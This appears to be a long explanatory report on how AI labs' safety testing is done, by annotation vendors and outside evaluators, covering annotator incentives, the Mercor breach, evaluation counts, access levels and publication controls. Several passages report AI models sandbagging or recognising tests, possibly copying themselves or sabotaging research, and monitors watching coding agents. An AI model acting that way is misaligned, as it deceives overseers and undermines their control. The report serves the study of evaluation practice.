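To finish 200 tasks in 24 hours without a break, a worker has to complete one about every seven minutes. With eight hours off, the limit falls to just under five minutes. Some tasks on Outlier may be that short, but *DistressBench*, which tests how models respond to people in crisis, has rubrics of up to 20 criteria. At just under five minutes per task, an annotator using a 20-criterion rubric would have about 14 seconds for each criterion and no time left to read the conversation.

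A change in the annotators' time limit can be mistaken for a change in the model. Suppose a model breaks the harm policy in 1% of its answers. Annotators with enough time catch 90% of the violations and wrongly flag 0.5% of the safe answers, so the measured violation rate is about 1.4%. If the vendor then halves the time limit, annotators start passing anything that isn't obviously harmful. They catch only 50% of the violations and wrongly flag 0.1% of the safe answers, so the measured rate drops to about 0.6%. A lab that tested its old model before the change and its new model after it would report a large improvement, even if both models were equally safe.

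If a new model's answers receive fewer violation labels than the old model's did, the lab can check whether the annotators' judging has changed by mixing the old model's answers into the new batch without telling them. If the old answers also receive fewer violation labels than before, the judging has changed. The same check works when the lab rewrites its instructions mid-project or the vendor triples the workforce.

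Pay rules affect difficult cases most. An answer that opens with a warning and becomes dangerous in its fifth paragraph takes longer to judge than a refusal. If the vendor withholds pay for time overruns, a careful annotator loses money on these answers. Pluralis requires annotators to explain every "unsure" label in writing. Under a strict time limit, this rule would discourage honest use of the label as well as lazy use.

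Pressure also gives annotators a reason to paste their work into a chatbot. If two people on a three-person panel secretly copy the same chatbot's verdict, that verdict is always the majority, and voting no longer reduces errors. If the chatbot is as accurate as one judge in the earlier majority-voting example, the panel will report a violation rate of 2.8% instead of about 1.0%.

If two of a lab's three annotators got their labels from the same chatbot, the lab might not notice, because the two would agree on every item and the agreement statistics would look excellent. One person with two accounts would cause the same problem. Chatbot use would do more damage if the lab were using the labels to check an automated grader, since it might then be comparing one model with another, or with itself. Identity checks can catch some duplicate accounts, and screenshots can reveal a chatbot open on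 the same computer, though not one on a phone. Planted items with known answers won't help much if a chatbot can easily answer them.

An annotator whom the vendor can dismiss without explanation has good reason to give the label a reviewer expects. Agreement would then rise without the labels becoming more accurate, and the lab would lose the sincere disagreements that show where its policy is unclear. Vendors could reduce this risk by judging annotators on their reasons as well as their labels and by letting them appeal.

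Recruitment determines whose judgement the lab gets. Handshake's graduates are well suited to checking an answer about chemistry, but may be less suited to judging what the public finds insulting or frightening. Google's experts and ordinary raters often disagreed about this in the DICES data. Frequent cancellations weaken even a well-chosen workforce, because people who have learned a harm policy leave and their replacements make the same early mistakes.

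Accounts such as Katya's and Victoria's show that these pressures exist, but not how much they change a particular safety score. A lab could measure the effect by having two randomly chosen groups of annotators label the same answers, one with a generous time limit and hourly pay, the other with a tight limit and pay per task. It could then compare both groups' labels with those of experts.

### The Mercor breach

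Hackers reached Mercor in March 2026 through LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in the library that collected users' login details. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The company said that it had acted quickly to contain the incident and that outside specialists were investigating.

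Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer specific questions about these claims. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the gang was allegedly asking $1 million for a copy, and outsiders did not know how much annotated data it held.

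The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says the attack exposed the methods that labs use to train their models. Mercor has not confirmed this. Meta suspended its work with Mercor because of the possibility and had not resumed it by July. OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations.

Contractors had filed at least seven proposed class actions against Mercor over a data breach by late April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). They allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputes what it calls speculative claims and says it complies with the law.

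No public evidence shows that safety test cases were among the stolen files, but the screenshots are a concern. A screenshot taken during an annotator's task can show the prompt, the model's answer and the rubric, so even a theft of personnel records could expose a confidential test. A lab that had sent test cases through Mercor would be wise to treat them as public and replace them, because a developer could train on leaked prompts without knowing where they came from.

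## How much of a lab's safety testing do outside vendors do?

Outsiders seem to run a minority of the safety evaluations that labs report. Public documents don't support a reliable percentage, and none of the major developers appears to publish one. The best evidence comes from the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies and summarises how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta tested four leading models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Outsiders ran about 29% of the evaluations in those summaries, or 17% on a stricter count. Neither figure includes much of the work by annotation vendors, which usually goes into tests that a lab reports as its own.

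### Choosing a denominator

The outside share of a lab's safety testing depends on whether you count evaluations or days of work. Suppose a lab runs 20 automated evaluations that each take one engineer a day, and five outside teams of two people run one evaluation each over 15 days. Outsiders ran 5 of the 25 evaluations, or 20%, but did 150 of the 170 person-days of work, or 88%. If a vendor's annotators also spent 250 person-days writing prompts for the lab's own tests, the outside share of the work would rise to 95%, while the outside share of evaluations would stay at 20%.

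The share of risk areas that outsiders examined is easier to find, because labs often list those areas. But this measure counts an afternoon of probing the same as a laboratory trial, so a lab could reach 100% by hiring one person for one day in each area.

Measuring outside testing by what labs spend on it would give more weight to the organisations that charge more. The Future of Life Institute lists AISI, CAISI and METR as having no financial ties to OpenAI, so their share of OpenAI's spending would be at or near zero. Annotation vendors would have a larger share, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of their revenue comes from safety testing.

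The influence of outside tests on the release decision probably matters most to the public, but it is the hardest to measure, because doing so properly requires knowing what the lab would have done without the test. A test that confirms the lab's own results may change nothing, while one unexpected failure can lead engineers to do more work on the model.

The best way to measure vendors' share of safety testing depends on the purpose. A lab planning its budget needs hours and costs. A count of evaluations is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a system card, provided that the lab reports who ran each one, because that reader needs to know which results are supported only by the lab's own claims.

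### Who tested four leading models

The Institute gathered its evidence from published documents and a survey of the companies, up to 3 June 2026. It lists these outside evaluators:

| Model | Outside evaluators and what they tested |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | AISI: cybersecurity and alignment |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Apollo Research: deception, scheming and deliberate underperformance; SecureBio: biology; Irregular: cybersecurity; CAISI: biology and cybersecurity; AISI: cybersecurity; unnamed red teamers: cybersecurity |
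| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, loss of control and manipulation |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Scale AI: resistance to harmful requests; Handshake AI: resistance to jailbreaks; Apollo Research: deception, loss of control and awareness of being tested; Irregular: cybersecurity; Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design: biosecurity |

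The Institute also lists METR under GPT-5.5, for AI research and loss of control, but notes that METR's work was not directly on that model. For Gemini, the Institute doesn't say which of the three firms tested which area.

Meta names the most organisations and is the only one of the four to name annotation vendors. Scale AI tested whether Muse Spark resisted harmful requests. Handshake AI tested it against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. The Institute doesn't report how many people the two vendors used, or whether the vendors designed the tests or followed Meta's instructions. If they followed instructions, their work would be closer to ordinary annotation than to specialist evaluation. Meta also owns a stake in Scale, which raises a question about Scale's independence.

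The other five companies disclosed much less. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 did not specify any outside testing. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing GLM-5. The Institute found no public mention by DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral of any such testing.

When the Future of Life Institute published its previous edition in late 2025, Google had described its outside testers as civil society and commercial organisations but had not named any. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests, also without naming the testers, and the Institute found nothing about outside tests of Meta's Llama 4. By July 2026, both Google and Meta had named their outside testers.

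Over the same period, the lists for the other two leading labs became shorter. OpenAI named nine organisations for GPT-5, including Gray Swan, the research group FAR.AI and Microsoft's AI red team, and five for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's list went from AISI and Apollo to AISI alone. Shorter lists don't necessarily mean that the labs cut back on outside testing, because labs may commission more outside tests for a new generation of models than for an update, and may not list every evaluator.

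Anthropic's list has since grown again. Its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, cites METR's tests of the model's ability to do AI research. AISI, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind the next versions before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A single model is therefore a poor guide to how much a lab uses outsiders.

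### Counting the evaluations

The Institute lists each model's evaluations under five headings: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, automated AI research, misalignment, and manipulation. It does not add them up, so the totals below are a new count from its summaries, not its own finding. They follow these rules:

- Each numbered entry counts as one evaluation, apart from five entries that describe a method or a line of reasoning and not a test.
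- An entry is internal unless the Institute credits someone outside the lab with running the test, even if an outsider wrote the questions.
- Each outside organisation counts once for every area it tested. This includes organisations that appear only in the Institute's separate summary of outside testing.
- Outside work is "unnamed" if the Institute doesn't say who did it in that area.
- "Not stated" means that the summary leaves unclear whether lab staff or outsiders ran the test.

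| Model | Internal | Outside, named | Outside, unnamed | Not stated | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 33% |
| Muse Spark | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| All four | 53 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 29% |

Anthropic's internal evaluations consist of three biology tests, a set of hacking exercises, three assessments of the model's ability to do AI research, four checks for misalignment and two simulated influence campaigns. The two outside tests are AISI's. The two marked "not stated" are red teaming by nine biologists and two chemists, whose employers the Institute doesn't name, and a biological design test in partnership with Dyno Therapeutics.

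OpenAI ran seven biology tests, four hacking tests, four tests of AI research, and three tests covering deception, misbehaviour by coding agents and the readability of the model's reasoning. The earlier table lists the six named outside evaluations. The unnamed ones are the cybersecurity red teamers' work and a bounty, continued after release, for people who could break the model's biological safeguards.

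Google's internal list has three tests for chemical, biological and similar weapons, two sets of hacking challenges, one benchmark of AI research, four tests for misalignment and two for manipulation. Google also reports outside testing in all five areas, but the Institute doesn't match the testers to the areas. The only named entry is a laboratory trial of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro by Panoplia Laboratories.

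Meta's internal list has two groups of tests on biology and chemistry, four on cybersecurity and four on loss of control, a heading that combines AI research with misalignment. The outside entries are Apollo, Irregular and the four biosecurity firms. The count excludes Scale AI and Handshake AI because the Institute's five headings don't cover ordinary harmful requests. Labs run many internal tests of that kind, so including only the vendors' tests would have inflated Meta's outside share.

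The count measures disclosure rather than effort, and it depends on the counting rules. Several outsiders often share one entry in the Institute's lists. If each shared entry counts once, and organisations that appear only in the separate summary are excluded, the outside share across all four models falls from 29% to 17%. OpenAI's share falls to 18% and Anthropic's to 6%, while Google's stays at 33%. Meta's falls from 38% to zero because the Institute's lists for Muse Spark credit no outsiders, and all eight of Meta's evaluators appear only in the separate summary.

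Meta's 38% also depends on counting one evaluation for each of the four biosecurity firms. The Institute says their work included threat modelling, experimental design and interpreting results, so some may have been advisers more than testers. If the four firms count as one, Meta's share falls to 23%, below OpenAI's and Google's.

Counting by risk area changes the order of the companies again. Google and Meta had some outside testing in every area for which they reported evaluations. OpenAI had it in three of four areas, the exception being GPT-5.5's ability to do AI research, and Anthropic had it in two of five. Because the order depends on the counting method, small differences between the labs mean little. But under both ways of counting evaluations, each lab ran most of the listed evaluations itself.

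The entries also vary enormously in size, since a large laboratory trial and a set of multiple-choice questions each count as one evaluation. Anthropic's single entry for hacking exercises includes a benchmark with 1,507 tasks, while one of OpenAI's AI research tests has 20 questions. Panoplia's trial had novices work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues did the same in a trial that would have taken nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone had attended every session.

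Many of the 53 internal evaluations also depend on outsiders' work. SecureBio wrote virology questions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used in tests they ran themselves. OpenAI used questions on practical laboratory knowledge from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and Google developed one of its sets of hacking challenges with an unnamed third party. Outsiders decided much of what these tests measured, although the labs decided how to run them and report the results.

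### Time and effort

No lab publishes how many hours its own staff, annotators and outside evaluators each spend testing a model. The Future of Life Institute's survey asked labs how long evaluators had continuous access before release. The longest period for GPT-5.5 was between two and three weeks, and Google gave the same answer for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the survey's previous edition, Google had reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google named more of its evaluators for the newer model but, by this measure, gave them less time. xAI had allowed more than five weeks for tests of Grok 4 by evaluators it didn't name.

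The length of an outside team's access is only an upper limit on how long it spent testing. A team with three weeks' access may test for three days, or have six people testing the whole time. The labs don't disclose enough to tell which.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, a more recent OpenAI model, is one of the few cases with a detailed timetable. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, 18 days after receiving access, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

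In that time, SecureBio tested an early version with OpenAI's separate safety filters off and found that the model itself rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably have had some protection anyway. Still, the test led to a fix, and counting evaluations would give it no more weight than a test that found nothing.

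Government institutes spend far more time on some tests. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy to see whether models could break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and almost all the human effort went into building the test.

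That makes it hard to attribute a share of the effort to any one model. AISI used the same network on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, so its five months of work could be divided among at least three models. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. Now that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds every time, AISI can still use the network to show that a weaker model is less capable, but can't use it to distinguish well between stronger ones. AISI will need to build something harder, so its effort per model may rise even if it tests no more models.

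Page counts in system cards are a rough sign of emphasis. In OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, sections on work by AISI and Apollo take up at most about four of the first 70 pages. Outsiders' biology and cybersecurity results would normally appear later, in the part on dangerous capabilities. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, according to its contents list, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement each get about 11 pages, while two categories concerned with models that undermine safeguards or hide their abilities get three pages between them. All three subsections in those two categories report evaluations by AISI and Apollo, and OpenAI relied on outsiders for most of what it reported there.

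### Influence on the decision

Outside testers can have little influence if their results arrive late. The Institute reports that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff. The results could still affect the public release, but not the decision to use it inside the company. Outside tests of Meta's Muse Spark, by contrast, finished before the model went into broad internal use.

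Even a lab's own formal tests may play only a small part in its safety decisions. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. According to the Institute, Anthropic based this conclusion on the trend in the model's general capabilities and on a senior official's judgement, based on how staff used the model day to day. Anthropic also tested the model on set research tasks, but treated the results as supporting evidence. An outside evaluator running similar tasks would probably have had limited influence on that decision, however good its work.

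Outsiders could also influence a decision by checking the lab's own evaluations. The Institute found no mention of any of the nine companies commissioning an independent review of its internal dangerous-capability tests for its latest models. OpenAI's methodology review for gpt-oss was such a review, but it covered a different model. Outsiders therefore added their own results to the evidence, but readers had to trust the labs' internal tests, which supplied the larger part of it.

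That may be starting to change at OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo, METR and the research organisations Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this.

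Goodfire's work with OpenAI will be hard to include in a count of evaluations per model. It examines training and monitoring, which continue between releases, so a month of work might produce no separate test for a system card. The work is also hard to classify as internal or external. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, to help them find and fix problems during training, but Goodfire also plans to publish its findings.

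The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates evaluations used to decide a model's risk level from "additional informational assessments". If OpenAI also marked who ran each evaluation, readers could work out how much of the evidence used in that decision came from outsiders. A count of outside tests alone wouldn't show this, because some may be only informational.

### Missing records

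The companies in these comparisons disclose more than most. For the AI Agent Index, researchers from Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and other institutions examined 30 prominent AI agents, including some that shop online or manage business records. They used public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. The researchers found no data from third-party testing for 23 of the agents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results.

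Seven agents therefore had some outside data and only five had internal results. Most developers probably test their agents but publish nothing, so these figures don't show that outsiders do more safety testing of agents than developers do. Many developers publish safety results for the language model an agent uses but not for the agent itself, even though its tools, memory and permissions can create new dangers. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of their own.

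Even in detailed system cards, the label "internal" can hide outside work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether the model can predict the results of biology experiments. OpenAI calls the evaluation internal, but it depends on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and in this case the card discloses their contribution. The card credits another biology evaluation, a simulation of laboratory work, to an outside organisation, Sequitur Research.

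Annotators' contributions are usually harder to trace. If the lab's engineers ran a test, the card can accurately describe it as the lab's own, even if a vendor supplied all the prompts and labels. The lab could note beside each test how many annotators worked on it, what they did and whether a vendor employed them, without revealing any prompts or naming the vendor.

Labs sometimes leave out the evaluators' names too. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, one company confirmed that it had used outside organisations but preferred not to name them. Anthropic named METR in the executive summary for Mythos 5.1. Three weeks later, the executive summary of its card for Claude Opus 5.5 attributed a similar finding about AI research only to "external testing". A reader of only the second summary could not look up the evaluator's record or ask it about the result.

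Some outside tests never become public. OpenAI told the Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, including for some of the testing by AISI and CAISI. Contracts can also restrict publication. Omitting these outside tests makes the outside share look too small, but a lab may also omit some of its internal tests, so the share could be overestimated or underestimated overall.

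### Could labs manage without vendors?

The largest annotation vendors' revenues include sales of training data, so they don't show how much labs need these vendors for testing. Among the four leading labs in the Institute's July comparison, only Meta listed annotation vendors as evaluators. The others may use just as many annotators without listing them, so the record doesn't show how much labs depend on these vendors as a group.

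Labs can probably manage without any particular annotation vendor. Meta went without Mercor for months after the breach, and Asplund thought that large customers could switch vendors cheaply. Labs can also recruit people directly, as OpenAI does for its red teaming network. Any new annotators do have to learn the harm policy, though.

Specialist evaluators seem harder to replace. Apollo tested models for three of the four labs in the July comparison. SecureBio worked for OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and Google also used its virology questions in their tests. This overlap suggests that few organisations have the necessary expertise, although labs may also choose the same ones again because they are well known and already have security clearance or contracts.

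The strongest evidence that a lab needs outside testers would be a serious problem that its own tests missed. SecureBio's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra comes close. OpenAI has its own biology team and a large set of biology tests, but according to SecureBio, it did not supply a version that refused properly until SecureBio reported the problem. SecureBio's account doesn't establish whether OpenAI already knew about the problem or would have found it before release. To answer that, labs would have to publish the problems outsiders found and what the labs' own tests had shown at the time.

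## What can outside evaluators see, and who decides what is published?

An outside evaluator's conclusions depend on what the lab lets it see. A model may refuse every dangerous request in the public product but answer most of them once the lab removes its safeguards. An evaluator with access to only one of these versions won't learn how the other behaves. The lab usually also has a say in what the evaluator may publish.

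### Kinds of access

An evaluator who can use only the public product can find out what an ordinary user could get from it, but not what information the model could give if it didn't refuse. Testing at this stage also comes too late to influence the release.

Labs use filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests to their models and dangerous answers from them. If a lab gives an evaluator access without the filters, the evaluator can see how the model itself responds, then send the same requests with the filters on to see how much protection they add. Even without the filters, the model may refuse because of its training. A helpful-only model rarely refuses, so if it fails at a task, it most likely lacks the ability. Its successes show what the model can do, but not what the public will be able to do with the released version.

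A model's reasoning text helps explain its answers. If a model gets a chemistry question wrong, the text may show that it had worked out the right answer and withheld it. METR and Apollo have used this text in their evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. Without it, Apollo would have had little reason to suspect that GPT-5.5 recognised many of Apollo's sandbagging tests. The text may leave out part of what led to an answer, so an evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in it can't rule out sandbagging.

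Internal documents let an evaluator check the lab's own work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes several ways to do this. Evaluators can rerun the lab's tests, which may expose a programming error or a result that changes with small differences in wording. They can review the test design and might find, for example, that a supposed test of bioweapons skill measures only general microbiology. They can also examine the lab's whole argument for calling a model safe, looking for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. A review of documents alone can miss differences between the safeguards on paper and the ones actually running.

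Some documents help evaluators attack the safeguards more effectively. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the reasoning text of the monitoring models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that this made weaknesses easier to find.

Staff interviews could show whether employees follow the written rules, such as those on who may use a helpful-only model. OpenAI's playbook lists interviews as evidence an assessment may use. The value of interviews depends on which employees the lab makes available and how freely those employees can speak. The Institute's survey doesn't cover interviews, so it is unclear how often labs allow them.

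### Three proposed access levels

Labs and outside evaluators have lacked a common way to describe the access evaluators get. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Each level includes everything in the one before.

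| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and reasoning text, early and helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Standing instructions, broad training topics, how the safeguards work, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 | A minor update or low-risk model |
| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Detailed methods of internal tests, tool settings | At least 20 | A large jump in ability |
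| AL3 | Reading and changing the model's internal activity, full access to the filters | Full internal reports and transcripts, details of the training data | More than 20 | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the outside result |

Charnock and colleagues call AL1 "black-box" access because the evaluator sees the model's inputs and outputs but not how it works inside. They call AL2 "grey-box" and AL3 "white-box".

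Deeper levels of access can make a test more precise, for example by letting evaluators see word probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then picks one. Suppose a question has a one-word answer, and the model has a 2% chance of giving a dangerous one. An evaluator with AL1 access who asks the question 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing the dangerous answer. An evaluator with AL2 access can read the 2% directly. AL2 also allows evaluators to retrain the model, which can bring out abilities that its safety training had hidden.

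With AL3 access, evaluators can search the model's internal activity for patterns associated with deception or sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate results, but their evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. They found no case of an outside evaluator using AL3 access on a closed model. They argue that labs could offer AL2 now, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing safeguards could probably handle any that remain. Some labs have already given outsiders parts of AL2, such as the ability to retrain models or see word probabilities.

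Labels such as AL1 already have more than one meaning. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the labels but moves the full reasoning text and the standing instructions from AL1 to AL2. Evaluators should therefore list exactly what they received, because readers can't tell from "AL1" alone whether the evaluators saw the model's reasoning.

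### Missed dangers and false alarms

An evaluator can miss a dangerous ability because the test ends too soon. OpenAI's playbook cites AISI's hacking tests on simulated computer networks, in which AISI raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. An evaluator limited to 10 million tokens would have underestimated the danger, and even AISI's result is only a lower limit.

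The software around the model also affects the result. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when this software condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts. An evaluator who didn't know about this feature could mistake a poor setup for a weak model. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding tool.

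Time limits have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. They rely instead on existing methods, which tend to reveal only the obvious problems.

Limited access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. METR more than halved its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon after reviewing the successful attempts. An evaluator without records of those attempts, or without time to read them, would have published the higher figure. An evaluator who knows nothing about the training data may also mistake memorised answers for skill.

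An evaluator who tests a model only without its safeguards can overestimate the risk from the public product, whose filters may block the model's harmful answers. Testing both versions can show whether a fault in the model is also a danger to the public.

### Time, query limits and data retention

The Future of Life Institute published labs' terms for one group of models in 2025 and for newer models in July 2026. The table gives the longest access any evaluator had, so others may have had shorter access.

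| Model and edition | Longest continuous access | Deepest access to the model | Does the lab keep evaluators' prompts and answers? | When outside tests finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | 2–3 weeks | Helpful-only | Not if the evaluator asks and it is feasible | After broad internal use |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 3–5 weeks | Filters off | No | Not given |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Over 5 weeks | Helpful-only | No | Before broad internal use |
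| GLM-4.6, 2025 | Not given | Helpful-only | No | Before, for scheming, awareness of its situation and hacking |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 2–3 weeks | Helpful-only | Not if the evaluator asks and it is feasible | After broad internal use |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | 2–3 weeks | Filters off | No | Not given |
| Muse Spark, 2026 | Not given | Helpful-only | Not given | Before broad internal use |

Anthropic isn't in the table because it didn't answer most of these questions. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for no more than a week.

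OpenAI and Google gave evaluators of their 2026 models less than the 20 working days (four weeks) needed even for AL1. Charnock and colleagues took that minimum from the EU's code of practice and wrote that no frontier company appeared to have exceeded it. xAI's answer about Grok 4 contradicts them, but it is hard to check because xAI didn't name its evaluators.

None of the labs in the table reported letting evaluators retrain a model or inspect its internal activity. Google's evaluators didn't get a helpful-only model either. They could switch off the filters relevant to their field, but the model's refusals could still hide its capabilities.

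OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI capped evaluators' queries, though at higher limits than for ordinary customers. Google and OpenAI said that technical constraints sometimes set the limit. Z.ai reported no cap for GLM-4.6. Caps make rare behaviour hard to find. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator limited to 500 attempts has only a 39% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 attempts.

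A lab that keeps an evaluator's prompts could spoil the test for later models by training on them. Google said it doesn't log or retain the prompts, although evaluators can agree to share prompts and answers so that Google can fix problems. OpenAI said it can't always switch off retention for new models and products before release. Evaluators who want to reuse a secret test may therefore have to decide whether evaluating a new model is worth the risk of exposing the test.

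The order of testing and internal use matters because a model can do harm inside the lab. OpenAI itself wrote in its 2026 answers that a model with strong hacking skills and a tendency to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research might succeed in doing so once staff were using it widely. But outside tests of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 finished after staff were already using the models widely. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with another model, which reads their reasoning and actions and flags anything suspicious. That may catch misbehaviour as it happens, but an earlier outside test could have revealed the risk before OpenAI gave staff broad access.

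The tested model may also differ from the released one. Google told the Institute that it made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and didn't mention them in the model's summary card.

### Confidentiality, review and the final say

Anyone who independently tests the public version of an OpenAI model can publish the results without the company's permission. A confidentiality agreement covers results from before the release, and evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish them. Evaluators therefore have the most freedom to write about the public version, from which they can learn the least about the underlying model.

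OpenAI's system cards contain either excerpts agreed with the evaluator or OpenAI's own summary of the evaluator's findings. OpenAI sends its summaries to the evaluator for fact-checking before publication, but has the final say over the text. The evaluator can point out a wrong number but can't insist that OpenAI include a warning it has left out.

Anthropic lets evaluators publish their work after reviewing and possibly redacting it, and also writes its own summary. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluators sent their initial findings to Anthropic, whose staff tried to reproduce them and compared them with internal results. Such an exchange can correct mistakes in both sides' work, and it also gives the company advance notice of criticism.

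The only arrangement Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro is a high-level summary, which Google writes and has the final say on. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, outside testers chose their own methods, then gave Google their analyses, raw data and test materials. Google's own experts reviewed the model's outputs, rated the severity of the harm and wrote the reports.

It is reasonable for Google to rate the severity of failures itself, because ratings from testers using different scales would be hard to compare, and Google's staff know the thresholds in its safety policy. But severity is a matter of judgement, and a tester who specialises in a danger may understand it better than Google does. If the tester considered a failure severe and Google rated it moderate, readers would see only Google's rating. Publishing both ratings would keep the common scale and show the disagreement.

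Bounty participants often have fewer rights. OpenAI's bounty for breaking GPT-5.5's biological safeguards put all prompts, answers, findings and correspondence under a confidentiality agreement. Participants in Anthropic's private programme may reveal only that it exists and that they took part. Google lets researchers decide when to disclose but expects advance notice. Keeping a working attack secret protects the public until the lab fixes the fault, but the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements also cover findings that would be harmless to publish.

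The Institute's survey let labs say that they had promised in advance to publish an independent report in full, without redactions, but none said so. Some findings are never published, sometimes at the evaluator's request, as with part of the work by AISI and CAISI.

### METR's work on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5

METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 shows how an evaluator can publish its own account despite these restrictions. METR examined whether the model could automate AI research, copy itself without permission or carry out sabotage. OpenAI gave its outside assessors early versions and the final candidates for release, and METR could read the model's reasoning text. Because METR did the work before release, OpenAI reviewed the report. METR then published it in full and said the review had not led it to change its "conclusions, takeaways or tone".

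Readers can't see what OpenAI asked METR to remove, but METR says the cuts didn't alter its message. A summary written by the lab gives readers no such assurance. Evaluators could include a statement like METR's in every report, and readers could then treat a missing statement as a warning sign.

According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI also assured METR in 2025 that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. If OpenAI's tests had shown the model to be much more capable, METR would have known that its own tests had missed something. However, METR had to trust OpenAI's description of results it hadn't seen. Charnock and colleagues place this kind of yes-or-no assurance at their lowest level of disclosure. At the next level, METR would also learn how OpenAI ran its tests and how uncertain the results were.

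METR also had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly. OpenAI told the Institute that METR had limited capacity and was prioritizing a longer pilot project, in which it regularly assesses the risks of automated AI research and loss of control at OpenAI. A continuing project could reveal problems that take months to appear, but GPT-5.5 was released without a METR result of its own. OpenAI didn't say in its survey answer what METR may publish from the pilot, so the public could learn less from it than from the GPT-5 report, even if METR sees more.

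### Why labs restrict access

The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving evaluators only the information they need and protecting trade secrets such as training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also says that rerunning a lab's tests takes time and computing power, and may require software that the lab can't share securely. It adds that few organisations can both do this work well and keep the material safe.

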